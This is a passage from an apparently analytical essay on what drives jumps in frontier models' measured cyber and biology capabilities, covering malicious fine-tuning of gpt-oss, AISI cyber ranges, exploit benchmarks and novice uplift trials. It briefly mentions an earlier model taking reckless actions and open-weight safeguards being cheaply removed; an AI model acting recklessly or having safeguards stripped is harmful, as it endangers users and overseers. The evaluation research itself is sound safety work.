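Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR considered o3 close to the High threshold in biology, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model that passed it might therefore have counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. METR also asked OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA, which led to the training set on errors in procedures. Without that change, a low score might only have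 meant that nobody had trained the model for the test.

METR also wanted OpenAI to report failures from refusal separately from failures of ability, and the version trained only to stop refusing largely meets this request. OpenAI turned down some other suggestions, including letting the model generate several candidates and keeping the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little benefit from doing it everywhere.

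The main disagreement was over what would have counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far it was from the threshold.

METR reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft. The assumed attacker does not cover some plausible cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

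Even so, OpenAI was more specific than many safety policies require, since Wallace and colleagues gave at least an approximate budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they justify the claim that their elicitation matches what attackers could do. One developer received 75% on this item for linking its effort to attackers' resources, although it didn't specify those resources or how much computation it would use for fine-tuning.

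Tests like this have become more important since 2025. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study in which open-weight models were comparable in capability to leading models, and researchers could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

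### Attribution and safety margins when the gap is unknown

If nobody has measured the gaps, the jump between two models' scores could overstate or understate the real one. Suppose testers are confident only that each model's gap is between 0 and *G* points. The real jump could then be up to *G* points larger or smaller than the measured one. With *G* = 8, the gain METR found for its GPT-4 agents, a measured jump of 30 points means a real jump of 22 to 38. With *G* = 53, the gain for GPT-4o on InterCode, the same measured jump might reflect no improvement.

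Analysts will also attribute the elicitation error to whatever cause they are studying. If testers put too little effort into eliciting the old model's capabilities, the points they missed will look like the effect of RL when both models share a base, and like the effect of pretraining when the bases differ. Giving both models the same scaffold and budget reduces this problem, but one may still be further from its best than the other. Fine-tuning both with similar effort would give a better comparison, though usually only the developer can fine-tune a closed model thoroughly.

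A developer deciding on safeguards has an easier problem because it needs to know only the new model's gap. It can allow for that gap by adding a safety margin *m* and treating the model as dangerous once *s* + *m* reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and the model scores 50%, a margin of 8 points leaves the model just below the threshold, while a margin of 15 puts it over. The margin can therefore decide the outcome, but there is little evidence for any particular size. METR suggests checking margins in hindsight by comparing the projected score with what the model could do after others had worked on it.

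Companies have tended to express their margins as judgments. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied on risk reports that cover all its deployed models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's margin was the distance between the fine-tuned model and the undisclosed High threshold. In biology that margin was probably small, since gpt-oss scored close to o3 on several tests and METR thought o3 was close to High.

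A margin also has to cover advances in fine-tuning and scaffolds made before the next test, which for a closed model may be only a few months away. For an open-weight model, it has to cover all later advances.

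## The cyber jumps of 2026 and their disputed causes

OpenAI's fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking in 2025, but newly trained models became much better at it over the following year. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above earlier trends. In December, AISI reported that two of OpenAI's Astra models had solved its hardest hacking test. Outsiders have to infer the causes from prices, checkpoints and tests that hold the setup fixed.

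### How large the jumps were

In November 2025, AISI estimated that its time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, and leaving out any single model moved this estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

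It is also unclear how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trends, because they solved almost all of the test's hardest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Near-perfect scores leave the upper limit of a model's time horizon almost unknown.

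*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, adapting the method Ho and colleagues used for general capability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the index moved in step with AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for task length, a 7-month lead would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long as expected, and a 3-month lead about 1.6 times. Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but their intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between them is less certain.

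The December result came from a new cyber range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut short one more.

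AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the difference. The range was easier than AISI intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had automated protection, but it had no real users and no defenders, human or AI, to respond to an attack. These weaknesses limit what the result implies about real companies, but they can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed if all three faced the same version.

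A change from no successes to only successes can still exaggerate the change in skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations on individual tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on both. The two were almost equal on evading detection, at 51% and 52%. Small gains in reliability on each step can add up to a large change over a long sequence, as on "The Last Ones".

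Reliability may not be the whole explanation. On Zero Energy, AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the hardened services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, but those had planted routes, so models may have had less need for it.

### Anthropic's account of the Mythos gains

Anthropic's red team called Mythos Preview's hacking skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy," in a post quoted by *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

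If so, the jump did not come from specialised hacking practice such as the RL on thousands of known software flaws that the MiMo-V2.6 team described. Pretraining and post-training both remain possible causes. A better base model could improve coding, reasoning and autonomy together, and so could more RL on ordinary programming. General and specialised training also overlap in this field, because a model that learns to repair faulty programs learns much of what it needs to recognise a security flaw.

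If general improvements caused the jump, Mythos Preview should also have jumped on tests unrelated to hacking, and it did. For its *System Card* (2026) on the model, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's capability index from hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and compared the recent rate of improvement of its best models with the earlier rate. The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model Anthropic took as the turning point. The range is wide partly because the trend includes few models and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

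Anthropic attributes this acceleration to "specific human research advances" but withholds the details as research-sensitive. It interviewed the people involved and gave external reviewers more information. It wanted to show that earlier AI models had not caused the acceleration by speeding up research, since AI-driven acceleration would have mattered under its safety policy. Showing this didn't require Anthropic to specify whether the advances concerned pretraining or post-training, and it doesn't do so in its discussion of the trend.

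The account is evidence against the simplest version of the pretraining view, in which Anthropic only repeated an old recipe with more computation. But the research advance could have been a method that made a larger run work, so scale may have contributed too. Outsiders can't check the account, and it covers general capability, of which hacking is only a part.

### The argument from model size

The main public clue to the size of Mythos Preview is its price. Anthropic set it at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access for defensive work. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the model could cost five times as much as one of Anthropic's Opus models. Larger models cost more to run, so the price suggests that Mythos Preview is much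 larger than Opus. Developers usually train larger models with more computation, and according to the scaling laws, more computation should improve many skills at once, as happened here.

Each step of this argument is uncertain. A price also reflects demand and the supply of chips, and Anthropic offered the model to a small group when no other model matched it. Even if the model is five times as expensive to run, outsiders don't know how much pretraining it received.

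Later Opus models offer some support for the scale explanation. Anthropic's frontier model before Mythos Preview was Opus 4.6, so Anthropic already had whatever methods produced Mythos Preview when it released Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On AISI's expert-level tasks, Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios from Irregular, Epoch AI lists 16.6% for Opus 4.8 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. If the advance had been a post-training method that worked equally well on any base model, Anthropic could have applied it to Opus and closed the gap. A larger base model could explain the remaining gap, but Anthropic may also have given Opus less RL or made its widely available models less willing to help with hacking.

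GPT-5.5 complicates the argument because it scored 71.4% on the same expert-level tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview. XBOW, a security company that tested both, found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. GPT-5.5 is therefore apparently cheaper to run and can match Mythos Preview on some tests, although not on the hardest ones. The Next Web described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, so new pretraining could have contributed to both April jumps, whether or not the new base models were much larger.

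### Two checkpoints of the same model

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which allows something close to a same-base comparison. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the early checkpoint. AISI later received a newer one, which Epoch AI identifies as the April version that Glasswing members use. AISI ran both checkpoints on "The Last Ones" and on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

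| Cyber range | Full completions, early checkpoint | Full completions, April checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The two checkpoints very probably share most or all of their pretraining. Anthropic made its first early version available to staff on 24 February and announced the final model on 7 April, six weeks later, which left little time to pretrain and post-train another model of this class. Anthropic also says it tested successive versions throughout post-training and changed how it trained the model at several points. AISI doesn't say exactly which version it tested first or what Anthropic changed afterward.

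With only ten attempts per range, luck could account for part of the difference. If the checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time on the range where the counts were 3 and 6, and about 11% of the time on the range where they were 0 and 3. A combined improvement this large across both ranges would occur by chance roughly 3% of the time. A real improvement is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. Reported counts can also change. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 fully completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later gave the figure as 3.

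Epoch AI's index places the early checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5, which was about 3 months ahead of trend, and the April version about 7 months ahead. This suggests that late training added about 4 months, though that figure is rough because it is the difference between two estimates with wide intervals. It would understate the contribution of post-training if, as seems likely, the early checkpoint had already been through some of it. The 4 months also cover only progress beyond the trend, so Mythos Preview's whole improvement over Opus 4.6 was larger.

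The comparison cannot show which kind of training was responsible. Anthropic may have continued RL on programming, or changed the model's behaviour in ways that happened to help. For example, it trained the model during this period to take fewer reckless actions. A model that stops forcing its way past obstacles may waste less effort on a 32-step task, or may give up some shortcuts that used to work. Fewer refusals would also raise the score.

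The result doesn't rule out a large role for the base model either. In its first tests, the early checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the same 100-million-token budget. That six-step lead came before the late training and may reflect a better base model, earlier post-training or both. The late training might also have produced a much smaller gain on a weaker base.

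The two versions also confused public debate. Some people who concluded that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview were relying on scores for the early checkpoint.

### Comparisons with the same harness and budget

AISI kept the scaffold and token limit fixed, so neither can explain the break in its trend. Other tests allow a direct comparison with Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two benchmarks built mainly by academic researchers. Both test whether a model can turn a known, patched flaw into a working attack.

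| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws used to take full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: successful attacks using the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |

On ExploitBench, every model in this comparison used the same harness, with a limit of 300 turns. The only other model on the leaderboard to take full control of any target did so with 2 of the 41 flaws, using a proprietary scaffold. On ExploitGym, both Claude models ran in Claude Code with the same prompts and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview may have written more tokens within these limits, but it is hard to attribute a tenfold difference to that alone.

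ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws permit a full attack. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% of the flaws, or about 584, as the maximum possible score. On this basis, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the attackable flaws and Opus 4.6 on under 3%.

The CyberGym result is less certain. The figures in the table come from Anthropic, but Epoch AI uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in the later system card for Opus 4.7. This change alone cuts the gap from 16 points to 9.

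These comparisons are good evidence that training made Mythos Preview better at building attacks, but they don't show how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from post-training. They also don't show that the model was the limiting factor in other kinds of security work, to which AISLE's criticism applies.

### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this work comes from the whole system and the security expertise built into it, with the model as one replaceable part. To test this, AISLE extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave it, with some background, to small or cheap models. Each model had to assess the code in a single reply, without tools.

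All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained an older, subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the OpenBSD code as sound. On a simple exercise where the code looked dangerous but was safe, some small open models beat larger and more expensive ones. Fort concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", with no model best at every task.

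The small models did only part of Mythos Preview's job, so these results are not strong evidence for the scaffold-and-budget view. AISLE gave them the right function, and in an operating system with hundreds of thousands of files, choosing where to look is a large part of the work. Fort says that these were not tests of finding flaws across a whole codebase, and that a well-designed scaffold would have to isolate the code first. As a scaffold ablation, AISLE's test replaced the search stage with people who knew the answer and then measured the stage after it.

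There was also a problem with false alarms. After publication, Chase Brower reported that one of the small models still found a flaw in the FreeBSD function when he gave it the repaired version. AISLE then ran six of the models three times on each version:

| Model | Flaw found in the original code | Repaired code recognised as safe |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
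| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models caught the flaw in all 18 runs on flawed code but also raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. In a program with 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, a model that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged two-thirds of the rest would produce 660 false reports. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because the repaired function still closely resembles a dangerous one. Even so, a 100% success rate on flawed code means little if the model would have reported a flaw anyway. The perfect record of gpt-oss-120b is encouraging, but it includes only three checks on repaired code. A model that raised false alarms half the time would still pass all three one time in eight.

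Fort accepts the problem but sees it as further support for his argument, because a good system would include a stage that filters out false reports. That is reasonable as a claim about products. AISLE says its system, often using non-Anthropic models, has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. Testing whether the claim explains the Mythos jump would take a different experiment that runs the small models inside a complete system on unsearched code and measures the real flaws found, the false reports and the cost.

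AISI's tests of open models come closer to this because they require the model to do the whole task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model, GLM-5.2, performed on narrow tasks like closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it performed like closed models released nearly seven months earlier, matching Opus 4.5 but falling well short of Mythos Preview. The tests don't include searching large codebases, and AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance. They still show that recovering the analysis of one isolated function is a poor guide to how far a model will get in a long attack.

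### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it. The evidence for a jump is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. In Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla, Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later turned this into a formal test, with Firefox's outer protections removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably.

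The test was narrower than its 250 trials suggest, because nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still led. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. AISLE's experiments also suggest that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws. AISLE's small models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a tight size limit. The small models proposed alternatives, which AISLE did not run.

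Evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret because spending rose at the same time. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview, was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. If older models could have found the same flaws with the same money, the rise would mostly reflect the larger budget rather than a more capable model. Some of the increase may also have come from OpenAI's models, which several of the same companies were using.

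Curl, a widely used software library, is a useful check because people and AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that few flaws remained, in which case even a much better model would have found little. Results from one project aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

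XBOW's tests, reported by The Decoder, give firmer evidence of some improvement in finding flaws. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW also judged Mythos Preview's precision unusually high for the number of tokens it used, which a larger token budget would not easily explain.

Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovering flaws comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Both strengths may result from its skill at exploitation, because a model that can build a working attack can check that a suspected flaw is real. Discovery and exploitation therefore interact in practice, even though the benchmarks measure them separately. A larger budget probably explains much of the rise in discovered flaws, but very little of the gain in exploiting them.

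### Evidence about the training stage

Anthropic has published only a brief description of how it trained Mythos Preview. In the system card's outline of training, it says that pretraining was followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model an assistant with the values the company wants. The outline doesn't mention hacking. This omission and the statement that the skills came from general improvements make a deliberate programme of hacking practice less likely. They don't show how much of the improvement came from RL on programming and how much from a better base model.

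For the Astra models, the difference between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 may be the best clue to the effect of post-training. According to the Wall Street Journal's report on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI hoped to do more RL on the same base model for later GPT-6 releases. If it did so for GPT-6.2 Astra, the Zero Energy results include another comparison between models with nearly the same base. Both models succeeded in every run, but the median time per successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. The roughly 2.6-fold reduction in cost would then be due to changes made after pretraining.

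That reading depends on a report of OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI may have changed the base after all. Faster servers could also have shortened the runs, and lower token prices could have reduced the cost. The comparison doesn't show what caused the larger change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved the range, to GPT-6 Astra, which always did. A new generation number suggests a new base model but doesn't prove there was one.

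Better post-training could still matter after benchmark scores reach their maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test on which Mythos Preview had almost no close rivals in May. Comparing later models' scores on that test will reveal nothing about their training unless evaluators also measure the time, tokens or attempts each model needs.

The developers already have much better material for working out what caused the jumps. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models during training, and AISI's two tests show that hacking scores can change considerably from one snapshot to another. If Anthropic ran the same tests on the base model and on a snapshot after each later stage, with a scaffold suited to base models, it could report how much each stage added, as the Olmo 3 team did for mathematics.

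## What the comparisons show about biology

Claude Mythos Preview improved less in biology than in hacking. It led Claude Opus 4.7 by 20 points on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, but Anthropic reports a lead of only 7 points (57% against 50%) on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but Anthropic draws a similar contrast in its system card for Mythos Preview. It describes "a striking leap" in hacking, while on known biological threats it considers the model's profile "effectively similar" to that of earlier models for assessing risk. If general improvements in coding and reasoning caused the hacking jump, they apparently helped less in biology.

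### Why biology might respond differently

Biology tests depend more on recalled facts than hacking tests do. A model can find out what an unfamiliar program does by running it, but it can't easily work out an undocumented laboratory trick by reasoning. OpenAI has a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, some of the test's questions are so obscure that a person might have to track down a paper's authors to answer them. Pretraining data and access to outside sources should therefore matter more in biology than in hacking.

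RL also has fewer automatic rewards to train on in biology, which has no equivalent of the flag that a computer can check in a cybersecurity challenge. Judging advice about a failed experiment requires an expert or a marking scheme written by one. Multiple-choice questions can supply an automatic reward, but they also reward good guessing.

Retrying a laboratory experiment takes far more time and money than retrying a hacking exercise that testers can reset. Someone growing cells may need days to discover a mistake, then has to buy new materials. More attempts at a written biology question only produce more answers, without anything like the flag that confirms success in a hacking exercise.

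Some parts of biology are closer to programming. When a model uses a protein's sequence to predict how the protein will behave, a program can score the prediction against measurements, so RL and larger budgets could help with these predictions much as they do with code.

### Removing biology text from pretraining

The cleanest experiment concerns pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 550 billion training tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of flagged words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They tested base models, so differences in post-training could not affect the comparison.

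The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that stand in for it. The test was seriously flawed, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, close to the 50% the researchers had set as good enough for their models in the experiment. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense.

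O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, less than 0.1% of the amount used in pretraining, and the models remained substantially resistant to relearning the filtered knowledge. Methods that suppress the same knowledge after pretraining stopped working after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

This is strong evidence that factual biology scores depend on a model's pretraining data. OpenAI's milder cut to the biology data for gpt-oss had little visible effect, so how thoroughly the data is filtered probably matters. But the experiment can't measure the effect of pretraining scale, because every model was the same size and trained on the same number of tokens. The models were also far smaller than leading ones.

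Filtering removed facts more than it removed the ability to use them. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and put a passage containing the answer in each prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well. A search tool could therefore replace much of the missing pretraining data, at least for published facts. This clearly fits the interaction view, since the tool's value depends on what pretraining left out.

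A higher biology score may not mean that a model knows more biology. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology documents deliberately filled with errors, hoping to suppress the knowledge further, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. Because false documents can't teach true facts, the researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Post-training on biology could raise scores in the same way.

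### What reasoning training adds

The evidence on reasoning training is much less clean. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the reasoning model o1 and its variants did "non-trivially" better than GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge. All the models beat the median expert's score of 57%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI also asked 46 biology experts to compare the models' answers with those of other experts, and found that o1 did about as well as o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, so a larger model brought no obvious advantage.

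Several causes could explain o1's lead over GPT-4o. Outsiders don't know whether the two share a base model, and o1 writes much more before it answers. GPT-4o might also have closed part of the gap if prompted to reason step by step. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 was trained on R1's output, which would blur a comparison in biology too.

Comparing scores from different system cards can be even more misleading. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 69% on the tacit-knowledge test, using the consensus of ten answers. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* gives scores of 68% and 72% on a test of the same kind, one with browsing and one without, for deep research, a later model that combines o1-style reasoning with web browsing. These figures suggest almost no progress, although OpenAI's direct comparison had already put o1 ahead of GPT-4o. Combining ten answers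 probably raised GPT-4o's score.

The same document allows a better contrast between the two fields. Without browsing, deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on university-level CTFs, but about 87% against o1's 86% on the biology questions from WMDP. The changes between the two models helped hacking much more than factual recall. These scores somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because 86% leaves little room for improvement and OpenAI had tested o1 on slightly older CTFs.

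Other biology questions did show a large gain. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, many of which require interpreting images, the version of deep research without safety training scored 62%, 21 points above GPT-4o. Reasoning training may help more with diagnosing problems than with recalling facts. But deep research could also browse the web, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

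OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) provides a closer match to a same-base comparison. It describes a model that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. On private questions about laboratory work, the new model scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The two models share the same earlier training, so a larger pretraining run can't explain the gap. Longer answers can't explain it either, because the new model used fewer tokens.

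Refusals could still explain some or all of the 7.4-point gap. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. If GPT-5.5 refused about 12% of the questions and would have answered them as well as it answered the rest, refusals alone would account for the gap. Testing a version of GPT-5.5 trained only to stop refusing, like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, would show how much of the gap comes from refusals.

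The gain was also narrow. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.5 on one virology test, and OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically on virology. The model also trailed GPT-5.5 Pro, which has roughly ten times the inference budget, on virology tests. More computation at test time apparently helped more on those tests than extra training in related subjects.

### With and without browsing

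Browsing is easier to isolate because testers can switch it off. OpenAI did this with deep research on several biology tests:

| Test | Gain from browsing |
|---|---|
| Open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 1 point |
| A second test of errors in laboratory procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 2 points |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 3 points |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 4 points |

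These gains are small, and the first amounts to about one question out of 108. Safety training had a larger effect in at least one case, lowering the score of deep research with browsing from 62% to 55% on the virology troubleshooting questions.

With browsing, deep research often found published solutions to hacking exercises, which inflated its scores. Given 12 attempts per task, it solved 55% of university-level CTFs without browsing and 91% with it. When OpenAI removed the attempts that had turned up published solutions, the single-attempt success rate with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39%, within the margin of error of the rate without browsing. The tacit-knowledge questions in biology had never appeared online, so the 4-point gain from browsing can't have come from finding the answers. Someone comparing only the raw scores with and without browsing would have drawn the wrong conclusion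 about which field benefited.

The effect of browsing probably depends on the facts a model has already stored. Wallace and colleagues credited browsing with much of the improvement in their biology version of gpt-oss. That model may have stored fewer facts than deep research, so searching would add more. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are an extreme case of this.

Extra resources can also lower a score. Anthropic asked its models to predict whether altered versions of a protein shell used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. In some runs the models had only their own reasoning, while in others they also had a specialised protein model or a set of public data. The most relevant public data came from a different version of the shell and could mislead. With this data, three Claude models and, to a lesser extent, Mythos Preview did worse than they had by reasoning alone, and worse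 than a standard protein model. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, kept its score steady. An evaluator who tested only with the data would have overestimated how much better Mythos 5 was at biology itself, because part of its lead came from better judgement about unreliable data.

Computational biology also gives the best evidence that repeated work can improve results. In another test, models predicted the measured properties of RNA sequences and proposed better sequences. Anthropic first gave them two hours and a million tokens, then 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. The most recent models improved on every measure except accuracy across the whole set of sequences. Because Anthropic raised the limits and added the reports at the same time, the test doesn't show which change helped. The result still fits the idea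 that biology behaves more like programming when a model can learn from scored attempts.

### Two trials of novices

All of these scores measure a model working alone. Two trials from February 2026 measured what novices could do with models from mid-2025, and their results were very different.

The larger effect came from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten people without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with models and without them. Another 47 with technical backgrounds typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. The researchers describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

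On virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts without models scored 22.2%, but they had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices generally had ample time.

Access to models did not improve novices' scores on one long virology task. They scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers gave every participant the most important paper on the subject and suspect this left little for a model to add. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given the right passage. Refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected the virology task, so the explanation is uncertain.

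The laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no improvement in completing the whole workflow, though its more detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

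Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with no benefit or even some harm. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

Models helped least on a task that required exact technical details, where they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but because of these errors it chose the right ones no more often.

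Both trials used leading models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The difference between a 3.5-fold gain and a possible 1.4-fold gain is therefore due to the tasks, the participants and what counted as success, and has little to do with how developers trained the models.

### From a higher score to more uplift

A jump in a model's benchmark score may produce a much smaller jump in uplift, partly because people don't get everything out of a model. In the computer-based trial, the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a test of molecular biology, while novices who could use several leading models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

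In the laboratory, participants who used the models more heavily were not detectably better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach manual skills better than reading instructions. Safeguards can't explain these modest results, because the researchers used models without safety classifiers. In the computer-based trial, where the usual safeguards applied, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

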